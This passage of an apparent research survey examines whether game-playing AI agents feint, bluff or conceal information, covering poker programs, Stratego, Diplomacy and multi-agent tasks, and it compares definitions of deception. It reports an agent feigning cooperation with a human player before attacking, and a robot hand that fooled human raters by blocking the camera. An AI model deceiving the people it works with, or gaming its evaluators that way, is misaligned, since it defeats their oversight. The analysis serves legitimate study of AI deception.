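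The same formula shows why the team gains nothing from a false signal against an adversary that has learned its habits. An adversary that thinks one landmark is the more likely target should stand on it, which makes its expected distance from the target D × min(p, 1 − p). This distance is concave in p and highest at p = 1/2, so the team gains nothing by moving the adversary's belief, as in the coin-tossing game that Renault describes. A false signal would help only against an adversary that kept making the same mistake, such as always following the first agent to move. That adversary would end up the full distance D from the target instead of D/2 on average.

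### Why this is concealment

Despite the task's name, the team suggests nothing false by covering both landmarks. Lowe and colleagues write that the agents "deceive" the adversary, and *Coding for Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reuses the task, says they "confuse" it. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) is more exact, saying that the agents cover all the landmarks so that the adversary does not know which one is the target.

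Lowe and colleagues write that the team covered all the landmarks around 94% of the time, but their table defines success as being close to the target, so the 94.4% doesn't show how often an agent stood on the false landmark. *MAVIPER* (2022) uses the same task but counts the team as successful only when it occupies all the targets at once.

The counts are grade 3 evidence of concealment, not grade 4, because a MADDPG team differs from a DDPG team in everything it learned, including how well it steers. For a controlled test, researchers could keep the MADDPG team fixed and train a second adversary that never sees it. If the concealment is complete, the two adversaries should do equally badly, because the first gains nothing by watching the team. Researchers could also record where the adversary ends up. If it stands on the wrong landmark in most games, the team is sending a false signal.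 If it hovers, or chooses both landmarks equally often, the team is only hiding which landmark is the target.

The team's concealment also worked less well against a more varied opponent. In another experiment, Lowe and colleagues trained agents with several sub-policies and picked one at random for each game, so that opponents couldn't adapt to just one. An adversary trained this way averaged 5.55 frames per game at the target against a team with one policy, compared with 4.25 for an adversary with one policy. When the team also had several policies, the average fell to 4.44.

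The covert communication task gives a cleaner measure because there are only two possible messages, so a random guess is right half the time. An agent called Alice sends a message to Bob, and Eve receives it too. Alice and Bob share a random key and lose reward when Eve reconstructs the message. With MADDPG training for all three, Bob reconstructed the message 96.5% of the time and Eve 52.1%. With DDPG training for Alice and Bob, the rates were 65.3% for Bob and 64.3% for Eve.

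In another task, keep-away, adversaries that don't know the target landmark try to push informed agents away from it. The version with a single agent on each side is a better place to look for a feint, because a lone agent has no teammate to send to the false landmark. It can hide its goal only by delaying or by first heading toward the wrong landmark. Lowe and colleagues report how long the adversary occupied the target, but not which routes the agent took.

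### Rock-paper-scissors on a map

In physical deception, the game assigns the secret at the start. In Running With Scissors, as in StarCraft II, the secret is a choice that the player makes and then has to carry out where the opponent might see it.

*Options as responses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a game that spreads rock-paper-scissors over a grid of 13 by 21 squares. Two players start with one rock, one paper and one pair of scissors each, and collect more as they move. The game ends when one player tags the other or after 500 steps, and the score depends on what both are carrying. Each player sees only 4 by 4 squares, about 6% of the map. But 18 of the 36 resource squares hold the same item in every game, so a player who finds the rock squares empty can infer that the opponent is collecting rocks, and can respond by collecting paper.

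*DeepMind Lab2D* (Beattie, Köppe and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of the game with a slightly larger map and a 5 by 5 view. Beattie and colleagues write that "policies involving scouting and feinting can also be learned" in this version, and refer to Vezhnevets and colleagues for details.

The scoring rule makes it possible to calculate what a feint would be worth. In Beattie and colleagues' version, let v be the shares of each item that a player carries and w the opponent's shares. The player's score is

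v_rock(w_scissors − w_paper) + v_paper(w_rock − w_scissors) + v_scissors(w_paper − w_rock)

If a player openly collects four scissors, and the opponent notices and collects four rocks, the player ends up with 1 rock, 1 paper and 5 scissors, counting starting items, and scores −0.33. If the player instead takes two rocks in the opponent's view and then collects four scissors out of sight, while the opponent responds to the rocks by collecting four papers, the player scores +0.13, so the feint gains the player about 0.45. Carrying the two decoy rocks still lowers the player's score, because without them the same scissors would have scored 0.33 against the opponent's paper. The opponent therefore has some reason to take visible rocks seriously, as the defender in Hendricks and McAfee's model has with a decoy force.

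### Scouting counted, feints not

Vezhnevets and colleagues measured scouting. Their agent, OPRE, has 16 sub-policies, called options, and a top-level network that estimates what the opponent is doing and weights the options accordingly. This network learns from the opponent's observations during training, but the finished agent plays without them.

To find out what each option did, the researchers forced the agent to use one option for whole games. They played 100 games per option against each type of opponent (rock, paper and scissors) and counted, among other things, the steps in which the agent had its opponent in view. Three options involved a lot of scouting. In one ordinary game, the agent crossed the map while its opponent was collecting rocks and looked at the rock squares. The weights on its options then changed sharply, and it collected paper and tagged the opponent.

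Vezhnevets and colleagues also tested whether agents trained by self-play could beat opponents they had never met, each committed to one item. Agents with standard networks did barely better than chance. OPRE won nearly as often as when it trained against these opponents directly, but by small margins, which the researchers attribute to caution learned from playing much stronger opponents in self-play. Collecting a mix of items is cautious because a player carrying equal numbers of each scores exactly zero against anyone. A mixed collection also tells a scout very little, but the experiment can't show whether this concealment played any part.

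The committed opponents are a poor test for feints. In training, they earned 10 points for each item of their own type and lost 5 for any other, so most of them would probably collect the same type whatever they saw. Beattie and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, since it trains a new agent against frozen opponents that each favor one item. A feint could help in self-play, where opponents scout and react.

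The scouting is therefore grade 3. The feinting is grade 1, because neither Beattie and colleagues nor the main text of *Options as responses* describes a particular feint. The remark by Beattie and colleagues may only be about what the game allows, like OpenAI's statement that Dota 2 agents must learn to trick their opponents.

A controlled test would be fairly easy in Lab2D because the designer decides what each player's view includes. Researchers could show the opponent a full set of rock squares after the player has emptied some of them, and check whether the player's later scissors still win. The simulation also runs fast, at about 250,000 frames per second on one processor core with two randomly acting players. The width of the view is also worth varying. Feints may be most useful at a medium width, because the opponent rarely sees the decoy with a narrow view and also sees the real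 collecting with a wide one.

### Feints built from templates

Liu and Peng, who built feints into their simulated boxers, define an action as the movement made in one time step and a behavior as a sequence of actions, such as a punch. They define a feint as a behavior that deceives the opponent and soon leads to high-reward actions.

Liu and Peng use several templates to make fake punches. One cuts the contact out of a punch. Another stops the arm partway out and plays the movement backward. A third uses only the last part of the arm's return, joined to its own reverse. They compare the templates to palindromes because each fake starts and ends in nearly the same posture.

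They also specify when a feint should work. Let t_B1 be the moment when the opponent finishes blocking, t_A2 the moment when the real punch lands, and t_B2 the moment when the opponent's next punch would land. The feint succeeds if

t_B1 < t_A2 < t_B2

If the fake is too short, the real punch arrives while the opponent is still blocking, and if it is too long, the opponent lands a punch first. In the paper's illustration, a fake punch to the head draws the opponent's guard upward, and a hook to the waist follows. However, the timing condition would also hold if the opponent had blocked for a reason other than the fake.

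A boxer that can feint has a second policy network for feints. When the boxer is nearly in position for a valuable punch to which its ordinary policy gives a low probability, the program simulates a feint, the punch and a few more steps. It then compares the result with that of the same number of steps under the ordinary policy. If the feint scores higher, the boxer carries out the whole sequence in the real game.

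The score for the simulated sequence has a short-term part and a long-term part, initially weighted 0.67 and 0.33. The short-term part gives much less weight to rewards during the fake than to rewards during the real punch, since a fake earns nothing by itself. A further term favors feints that lead to situations the ordinary policy would rarely reach.

The program chooses the whole sequence before the fake begins, so these feints are planned by design. But Liu and Peng did not measure whether the opponents responded to the fakes.

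### What the added feints gained

Liu and Peng built the boxing game on the particle simulator that Lowe and colleagues had used, and trained the boxers with four methods, including MADDPG. The boxers move on a flat plane with 22 behaviors from an animation library. Only one boxer in each game could feint, and it earned higher rewards, whereas two boxers without feints usually earned about the same. In the six-player game, the feinting boxer also outscored its teammates, which was possible because each boxer collects its own reward.

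The charts have no error bars, and Liu and Peng did not release their code. Under one method, MASAC, the same boxer also seemed to move ahead in the comparison without feints. Liu and Peng attribute this to the method's instability.

A larger problem is that the feinting boxer also had a second network and could try out sequences in simulation before committing to them, while the other boxers had neither advantage. Looking ahead would probably help a boxer even if it never faked a punch. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary boxer the same lookahead with real punches only, but Liu and Peng report no such control. They also don't make clear whether a boxer's network receives the position of its opponent's arms. If it doesn't, an unfinished punch can't fool it.

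Liu and Peng tested the method in another six-player game, adapted from AlphaStar and based on 888 ordinary policies. They measured exploitability, the amount that players could gain by switching to their best replies, which is zero at equilibrium. It was about 0.049 for agents with feints and 0.097 for agents without them. However, they calculated it with their own reward formula, which gives credit for the effects of feints, rather than from wins and losses. Since they supplied these feints too, the result is not evidence that AlphaStar feinted by itself.

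The feints generally add less than 5% to the computing time per game. The program prepares the templates once, before training, and runs only one of a boxer's two networks at each step.

### Designed and discovered feints

Liu and Peng's boxers could learn when to feint, but the researchers had already supplied the movements and a scoring rule that favored them. Lowe and colleagues supplied no tactic, so the agents had to discover for themselves that they should cover the landmarks. But the team's reward rose with the adversary's distance from the target, which strongly encouraged concealment. A feint in Running With Scissors would be more fully a discovery, because the score depends only on what the players carry at the end.

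Liu and Peng argue that training alone might not find feints because most methods discount later rewards, so the punch that follows a fake counts for less than one thrown immediately. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Lowe and colleagues used, a reward ten steps away keeps about 60% of its value (0.95¹⁰). This makes feints less attractive but doesn't rule them out. A 10-point punch that lands after a ten-step fake still counts for about 6 points, while an immediate 10-point punch that lands half the time is worth 5 on average.

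Researchers could use the templates to check this argument, because the templates describe exactly what an unfinished punch looks like. If the game lets boxers break off a punch partway, a program could search for such punches in the games of boxers that trained without templates. It would count against the argument if unfinished punches became more common during training, especially just before a real punch to another part of the body. The argument would be more plausible, at least for this game, if such punches never appeared under any of the four methods.

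## Bluffs and false signals in poker, Stratego and Diplomacy without talk

Researchers looking for feints, such as fake punches, first need a rule for what counts as one. In poker, a bluff is a bet on weak cards, and the computer that deals the cards also records them. Because the player already held those cards when betting, a later change of plan can't explain the bet. Researchers still have to show that the bet was not a blunder and that it was profitable.

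### How Libratus computes a bluff

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with five face-up cards that everyone shares. Players bet in four rounds and can bet any amount up to all their chips. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, plays the two-player version.

That version has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for any computer to visit. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe how Libratus first solves a smaller version, which treats similar hands as identical and allows only some bet sizes. The program plays simulated hands against itself and keeps a running total, called regret, for each action at each decision point:

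R_T(a) = Σ_t [v_t(a) − Σ_b σ_t(b) v_t(b)]

Here v_t(a) is what action a would have earned in simulated hand t, and σ_t(b) is the probability the program gave to action b in that hand. The regret for an action grows when that action would have earned more than the program's current mixture of actions, and the program then chooses it more often.

In an invented example, a player with a hopeless hand can give up and earn nothing more, or bet $100 into a $100 pot. If the opponent folds 70% of the time, the bet earns 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = $40 on average. A program that bets half the time averages $20, so its regret for betting rises by 20, its regret for giving up falls by 20, and it bluffs more often. The opponent's regret for folding then falls. Once the opponent folds only 30% of the time, the bet loses $40 on average and the program bluffs less. In two-player zero-sum games, the average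 of all these strategies approaches an equilibrium, as in fictitious play.

On the last two rounds, Libratus replaces this rough solution with a finer strategy for the position it has reached. It solves the position for every hand it might hold, because if it solved for its actual cards alone, an opponent who knew the strategy could infer them from its bets. It weights each hand by how likely its earlier play makes that hand, which is also how likely an opponent who knew its strategy would think it. Libratus is therefore closer to model-based misleading play than agents that learned only by trial and error, although it models an ideal opponent and not the person at the table.

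Brown and Sandholm describe Libratus as using stored regrets and probabilities, and mention a neural network only in a rival program, although Dharna and colleagues call Libratus "neural-network-based". Researchers studying its bluffs can therefore look up what it would do with a weak hand without using a probe, because the strategy lists a probability for each action.

### Bets a hundred times the pot

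In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in two-player poker. It beat each of them and won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory opening bet. Card Player, a poker magazine, gives the professionals' total loss as 1,776,250 chips, or about 15 chips a hand.

In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown said people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held $100 or $200. He said a professional holding the second-best possible hand might then think for five minutes about whether to match the bet.

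The rule from *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* explains why this was so hard. A player who bets the size of the pot can include one bluff for every two strong hands. For a bet of $10,000 into a $100 pot, the rule allows 99 bluffs for every 100 strong hands, and an opponent whose hand beats only the bluffs should call about 1% of the time. If the strong hands are all the best possible hand, the second-best hand also beats only the bluffs, so it is worth no more than a mediocre hand.

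Brown adds that huge bets work only with the right balance of hands, and that good players had avoided them because bad players make them for no reason. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that Libratus also sometimes answered a raise by raising again with weak cards. Sandholm told the Washington Post that he would teach his 10-year-old daughter not to make that play.

The evidence for these bluffs is grade 2 because it consists of the developers' descriptions. Brown and Sandholm's article gives the margin of victory but not how often Libratus bluffed. The material for grade 3 existed, because at the end of each day the developers gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held, whereas players normally see an opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands.

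The logs also make it less likely that Libratus won because its opponents misjudged how often it bluffed. Each evening the professionals could check how many of its large bets had been bluffs. A professional who learned the right proportion was in the same position as the defender in the feint game, who knows the odds and still goes to the wrong place in many games. Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents' habits. It used their bet sizes to find gaps in its own strategy, which it filled overnight.

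### One filmed bluff by Pluribus

Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2019) computed its basic strategy by regret minimization in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, Pluribus searches for a better strategy for its current situation.

Pluribus's search lets every player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand, one of which leans toward folding and another toward calling. This keeps the search mixing its actions. If opponents' strategies were fixed, two actions that do equally well at equilibrium, such as bluffing and giving up with a weak hand, would have the same value, and the search could settle on bluffing every time. A strategy that always bluffed would do badly against opponents who lean toward calling.

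According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus beat Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, who each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. It also won a 10,000-hand experiment against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. A video in the university's announcement shows Pluribus making "a massive bluff against pro players" and winning the hand.

The video is grade 2 evidence that Pluribus bluffed once, but a program that made the maximum bet on every hand would eventually produce the same video. Suppose Pluribus made 300 pot-sized bets in the last round. If 100 were bluffs, the proportion would match the rule above, and an opponent with a middling hand would gain nothing by always calling or always folding. If only 10 were bluffs, opponents could safely fold, and if 250 were, they could profit by always calling. A video of one bluff would look the same in all three cases.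 Counting the bluffs would distinguish them, because chance typically moves the proportion by less than 3 percentage points in a sample of 300.

A count of bluffs would be more useful for Pluribus than for Libratus. With six players, regret minimization is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so theory can't supply the bluffing frequencies. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) lists a data archive that could be used to start the count if it includes the players' private cards.

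An older experiment came closer to showing how an opponent responds to a bluff. Hurwitz and Marwala (2007), in *Learning to Bluff*, trained four agents to play the card game lerpa. Each player gets three cards and either folds or stays in, and anyone who stays in without winning a trick loses three chips. In one deal, an agent named Randy stayed in with a poor hand, and another agent, Roderick, folded a good one. The researchers replayed the deal until Randy, who kept losing to a third agent, learned to fold, at which point Roderick immediately began to stay in.

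That resembles a test in which the opponent's response disappears when the misleading act is removed, but Randy lost chips every time, so the bluff gained it nothing. All the agents were also still learning from the same cards, and Roderick may simply have learned how this deal tended to end. The evidence is grade 2 because it is a single hand chosen by the developers.

### DeepNash and the hidden pieces of Stratego

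In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and two pieces reveal their ranks only when one attacks the other. A player can set up the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 private hands in hold'em, so methods like Libratus's, which consider every hand a player might hold, are impractical. *Mastering the Game of Stratego* (2022) introduced DeepMind's DeepNash, which instead learns a neural-network policy by self-play, without human games or search.

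As the feint game showed, plain self-play can circle around an equilibrium without reaching it. DeepNash's learning rule, Regularised Nash Dynamics, adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_reg. If a is the player's action and b the opponent's, the modified reward is

r′ = r − η log(π(a)/π_reg(a)) + η log(π(b)/π_reg(b))

where η sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty in place, learning settles at a single point, but that point lies somewhere between the reference and the equilibrium. The rule then makes this point the new reference and starts again.

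With η = 0.2 and both references starting at 50%, the rule makes play in the feint game spiral in toward the equilibrium, where the attacker strikes A with probability 0.6 and the defender responds with probability 0.7. The two probabilities settle first at 0.66 and 0.57, then at 0.69 and 0.67, 0.65 and 0.73, 0.61 and 0.74, and 0.58 and 0.72. AlphaStar's penalty, by contrast, always pulled toward the same policy, which imitated human players.

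In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and ranked third there. Its opponents may have been weaker than these results suggest. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival program, point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most players had left Gravon by then and that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

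Two positions from DeepNash's Stratego games on Gravon illustrate concealment. In one, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but it knew the ranks of its opponent's strongest pieces and its own remaining pieces were all hidden. Its value function estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. In the other, it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but its policy gave this move zero probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9.

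Both examples are grade 2, but the second would be easy to test. The network's input records what the opponent knows about each of DeepNash's pieces. Researchers could mark the 9 as already revealed, leave everything else unchanged and see whether DeepNash now captures the 6. If it does, it had declined the capture to keep the 9's identity hidden. If it still declines, it may have been avoiding the capture to keep the 9 where it was.

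The developers also describe three bluffs. In the first, the Scout that chased an 8 passed for a strong piece. In the second, DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In the third, DeepNash brought a Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it could easily pass for the Spy, the one piece that defeats a 10 by attacking it. A few moves later, DeepNash's 7 captured a 5 that could otherwise have taken the Scout and exposed it.

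These moves are unlikely to be noise, because DeepNash's developers remove low-probability moves from its policy before it plays. A Scout that attacks an 8 is lost, so the chase was a threat only if the opponent might mistake the Scout for a stronger piece. To keep up that impression, the Scout has to move one square at a time, because no other piece can cross several squares in one move.

The other two bluffs are grade 2, like the Scout chase, and the developers chose all three from 50 games. They say they use words like "deception" because a human observer might naturally describe the moves that way. Complete game records show each piece's true rank, so researchers could find every case where a weak, unrevealed piece threatened a stronger one and count how often the opponent retreated. They could then compare these with cases where the weak piece had already been revealed.

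### Ataraxos, the 2025 program

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, also learns from self-play without human games. Its training starts with a strong penalty and large updates and later reduces both together, which prevents the circling at much lower cost. Unlike DeepNash, it searches during play. A second network, trained on Ataraxos's own games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program plays out candidate moves on boards filled in with these predictions, then adjusts its policy toward the moves that did best.

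Training used 16 high-end graphics processors for a week and another 4 for four days, and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on what one of its developers remembered.

In a 20-game series over three weeks, reported by Sokota and colleagues, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. This series was harder to win by an unfamiliar trick than DeepNash's Gravon games, because Niemeijer knew that he was playing a program that would not adapt to him and that he could reuse any weakness he found. He also earned $100 for each win. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against players who volunteered to try it.

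Players told the developers that Ataraxos uses some bluffs less often than people do, and uses others that people consider far too risky. They also found it hard to identify its pieces from their moves. These remarks are grade 1 evidence of bluffing because they come from observers. The records of all 20 games against Niemeijer are public, so others could check the remarks against them.

Hiding the Flag is better documented. A player loses when the opponent captures their Flag, so many players surround it with Bombs. Ataraxos fully surrounds its Flag with Bombs in about two thirds of its setups but not in the rest, so an opponent who finds Bombs can't be sure that the Flag is behind them. This frequency is grade 3 evidence of a mixed strategy that conceals the Flag, but it doesn't show how many games the uncertainty wins.

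Researchers could also measure bluffs with the network that estimates the ranks of hidden pieces. Given Niemeijer's view of the board, it would estimate the ranks of Ataraxos's pieces, and a bluff would appear as a weak piece that it gives a high probability of being strong. These estimates would show what an opponent familiar with Ataraxos's habits should believe, and Niemeijer's moves would show whether he believed the same.

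### Signals between silent neighbours

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, and everyone sees every army and fleet. Each turn, the players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time, so the only hidden information is what each player intends to do. Diplomacy therefore has the uncertainty about plans that poker's records remove.

In Diplomacy without messages, players signal through their orders. For example, a player can order a support hold, which adds one unit's strength to the defence of a neighbouring unit, even another player's. Signals that sacrifice nothing carry no information in a zero-sum game, but two neighbours in Diplomacy can both gain by leaving each other alone and attacking someone else. A friendly order can therefore be informative, and for the same reason it can mislead.

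Meta's agent for Diplomacy without talk, Diplodocus, learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from an imitation of human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament in which two versions of Diplodocus played with 62 people. Both scored higher on average than every other participant who played more than two games.

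Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, described one game against Diplodocus in an account that Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026. He played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players would often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly gave support holds to his units. Zijlstra writes that these "served no tactical purpose" and seemed to offer cooperation. When he began to work with Diplodocus and left himself a little open, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

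One reading is that Diplodocus gave the support holds as a false signal, so that Austria would lower its guard. An expert could see no other use for the orders, and the attack came as soon as they had worked.

The timing fits a change of plan just as well. Diplodocus may have supported Austria because cooperation was its best option while the border was guarded, then attacked because the open border made attacking better. Training could also have produced an intermediate habit of befriending a neighbour and attacking only if the neighbour becomes exposed. In that case, the friendly orders may have survived training because they create opportunities to attack.

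The support holds could also come from the human games that Diplodocus learned to imitate, since people use the same signals. In that case, it might have learned only the timing of its attacks from competition.

Zijlstra's account, one player's recollection of one game without a game record, is grade 1. It is the only case in this section with testimony from the player who was misled. Zijlstra knows that he trusted Diplodocus and acted on that trust, whereas a commentator can only guess whether AlphaStar's opponents believed in a threat.

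He also describes games in which Diplodocus, as Germany, built mostly fleets and left its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack, because they thought a Germany built around fleets was no threat to them. The fleets were an accurate signal, since Diplodocus did commit its forces to Scandinavia. The French players' mistake was to leave an easy target alone.

Meta's researchers could test the effect of the support holds with the model of how people play that Diplodocus's training also produced. The model could play Austria in many games restarted from the turn before the first support hold. In half of the games, the program would replace each support hold with an order to stand still. If Austria guarded its border less in the games that kept the support holds, and Italy gained more as a result, the evidence would reach grade 4.

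To separate the two readings, researchers could make Austria guard its border whatever Italy does. If Italy still attacked at about the same time, it was probably planning the attack while it sent friendly signals. If it kept cooperating for the rest of the game, a change of plan or the conditional habit would be a more likely explanation.

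## Do these tactics count as deception?

Zijlstra lowered his guard because he trusted Diplodocus, and most people would say the program deceived him. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers define deception differently, and three cases show where their definitions conflict.

In the feint, a squad marches west in full view, the enemy's army goes to meet it, and the main force attacks in the east. In the bluff, the second player in Kuhn's three-card poker bets with the 1, the lowest card, and the first player folds the 2. In the shelter example, the hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game lock themselves behind boxes. If we assume for now that each move had the effect it seems to have had, the only open question is how to define deception.

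### Intending a false belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional view that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. Lying requires a statement, but deceiving does not. In an example of Kant's, a person packs a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. Unlike lying, deceiving also requires that someone is taken in, so a decoy that the enemy ignores is not deception.

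A human general who sends the squad west deceives the enemy commander if the commander comes to believe that the attack will come there. A human who bets with the 1 deceives an opponent if the opponent comes to believe that the card is the 3. Building the shelter does not fit the definition, because a seeker looking at a closed ring of boxes has no false belief about where the hiders are.

Some philosophers define deception more broadly. Chisholm and Feehan also count keeping someone from a true belief, which they call negative deception. James Edwin Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, doubts that this is deception, because the person may only be ignorant, like someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia, and not mistaken, like someone who thinks it is Riga. On the broader definition, a StarCraft II player who hides a Dark Shrine in a corner deceives the opponent. The shelter is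 a poor fit even under this definition, since it shows the seekers where to look.

The traditional account of deception is hard to apply to a neural network because it requires the deceiver to have an intention and a belief. Thomas Carson's version weakens the belief condition, so the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the claim is true. In the example behind it, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe convinces a woman that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. A network with no belief about where it will attack could meet this condition, but it would still have to intend the enemy's mistake.

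### Signals that mislead

Some butterflies mislead predators without intending to, so biologists often define deception by its effects. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, adapts this functional definition to AI. Roughly, a signal is deceptive if its usual meaning is false in this case, the receiver responds as though it were true, and the sender benefits.

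Deceptive signals depend on honest ones. *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2019) explains that biologists expect signals at evolutionary equilibrium to be reliable on average, meaning that a receiver does better overall by responding to them than by ignoring them.

The feint is therefore deceptive if squads that march west usually attack in the west. The bluff is deceptive because the replier usually holds the 3 when betting. The shelter is not deceptive, because a closed ring of boxes usually has hiders inside, and this one does. An empty shelter would be deceptive if the hiders built it to attract the seekers and hid elsewhere.

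A signal doesn't have to be true very often to keep working. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, explains that the necessary reliability depends on the cost of ignoring a true signal and the cost of responding to a false one. If these costs are I and R, responding pays as long as the share of true signals is at least

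R / (I + R)

In the feint game, ignoring a real attack on A lowers the defender's chance of winning by 0.4, and responding to a feint lowers it by 0.6. The defender should respond if more than 0.6 of shows of force are real, and at equilibrium exactly 0.6 are. If the losses were 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the defender should respond unless more than nine shows of force in ten were feints. A defender who often chases decoys may therefore be playing well.

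The functional account avoids the question of whether a network has intentions, but it requires evidence about the opponent. The 2025 survey gives three signs that a misleading signal is not an accident: it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does in controlled tests. The survey lists AlphaStar's reported feints as deception, but nobody has published evidence of any of these signs in AlphaStar's games.

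The survey's formal definition also requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's. It does not refer to intentions, but applying it to a network still requires some way to determine what the network believes.

### Systematic false beliefs

Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They don't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals, and suggest asking whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. Feints and bluffs both count by that standard, and their survey lists AlphaStar and Pluribus as examples.

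Another of their examples shows how little awareness this account requires. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the approval of people who watched through one camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Park and colleagues note that the system was not explicitly aware of the people judging it. The hand and the hide-and-seek shelter both block a view, but only the hand gave viewers a false belief, so the shelter does not count as deception on this account either.

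The phrase "outcome other than the truth" excludes nothing in a competitive game, because every agent is trained to win rather than to inform its opponent. Whether a tactic counts as deception therefore depends on what "systematic" means. It could mean that an agent regularly leaves opponents with false beliefs on particular occasions, or that their beliefs are wrong on average. Park and colleagues write of regular patterns that tend to create false beliefs, which suggests the first, weaker meaning, but the one filmed hand they cite for Pluribus is not enough to show a regular pattern.

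### Deception in causal games

Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors proposed a formal account in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using causal games, which are diagrams of how the players' decisions and the facts of a game affect one another. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition and turn it into a program. A sender deceives a target about a claim if

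- the sender intentionally causes the target's decision,
- the target has a false belief about the claim, and
- the sender does not believe the claim.

An agent's behaviour determines both what it believes and what it intends. It believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if some other policy would serve it equally well were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

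Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only its commander knows which. The commander defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this choice and then decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The commander gains 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one.

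At equilibrium, the commander always defends and the enemy attacks only armies that retreat. The commander earns 3 points with a strong army and 2 with a weak one, for an average of 2.9. An honest commander, who retreats when weak, would earn 3 and 1 in the same cases, an average of 2.8. If the enemy were never going to attack, the commander would earn 3 every time by being honest, and would prefer to be. By the test, the commander therefore defends a weak army to prevent the attack. The enemy holds back as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, so when the army is weak, the enemy has a false belief and the commander has deceived it.

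The feint counts as deception by the same reasoning. The enemy's army would have gone east if it had seen the eastern attack coming, and the attacker would not have needed the squad if that army were certain to go west anyway. The bluff also counts, since the replier would have no reason to bet with the 1 if the opener were certain to give up the ante even without the bet. The shelter does not count because the seekers do not act on a false belief, although the hiders do intend to stay out of sight.

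On the causal-game account, the sender must intend to cause the target's decision, whereas on the traditional account it must intend to cause the target's belief. An agent that treated its opponents as moving obstacles, with no idea that they had beliefs, could therefore deceive them on the causal-game account but not on the traditional one.

### Correct odds and wrong guesses

In the war game, a defending army is strong nine times in ten, and the enemy knows this. Sahbane and colleagues still class the tenth case, when the army is weak, as deception, but it is harder to classify under the other accounts. Under the traditional definitions, a person either believes something or doesn't. An enemy who is 90% sure that the army is strong probably counts as believing it. It is much less clear that the defender in the feint game, who is 60% sure of an attack on A, believes the attack will happen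 there.

One way to judge whether a particular signal was deceptive is to ask whether it moved the receiver's estimate away from the truth. In Kuhn's poker, an opener who holds the 2 and sees a bet correctly increases the estimated chance that the replier holds the 3 from one half to three quarters. If the replier actually holds the 1, the bet has moved the opener's estimate further from the truth, even though the opener reasoned correctly.

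The result is different in the feint game, where the defender's estimate stays at 60% after they see soldiers at A. By this measure the gathering misleads nobody, and a defender who responds to a feint has just guessed wrong. In Hendricks and McAfee's model, a report of force at the decoy does change the defender's estimate.

The causal account doesn't distinguish these two kinds of mistake. A defender who responds to a feint acts as though the attack will come at A, so on this account the defender falsely believes it will. If the same defender stays at B, the account implies the opposite belief, even though the defender's estimate is 60% in both cases and only a random choice has changed.

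*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a similar case from biology, a game in which high-quality males always send a costly signal and low-quality males sometimes do. Females who see the signal sometimes accept the male and sometimes refuse, so both choices must be equally good for them on average. With the payoffs given, that happens when half of the costly signals come from high-quality males. A female who knows these odds still sometimes accepts a low-quality male, and the paper presents this as genuine deception.

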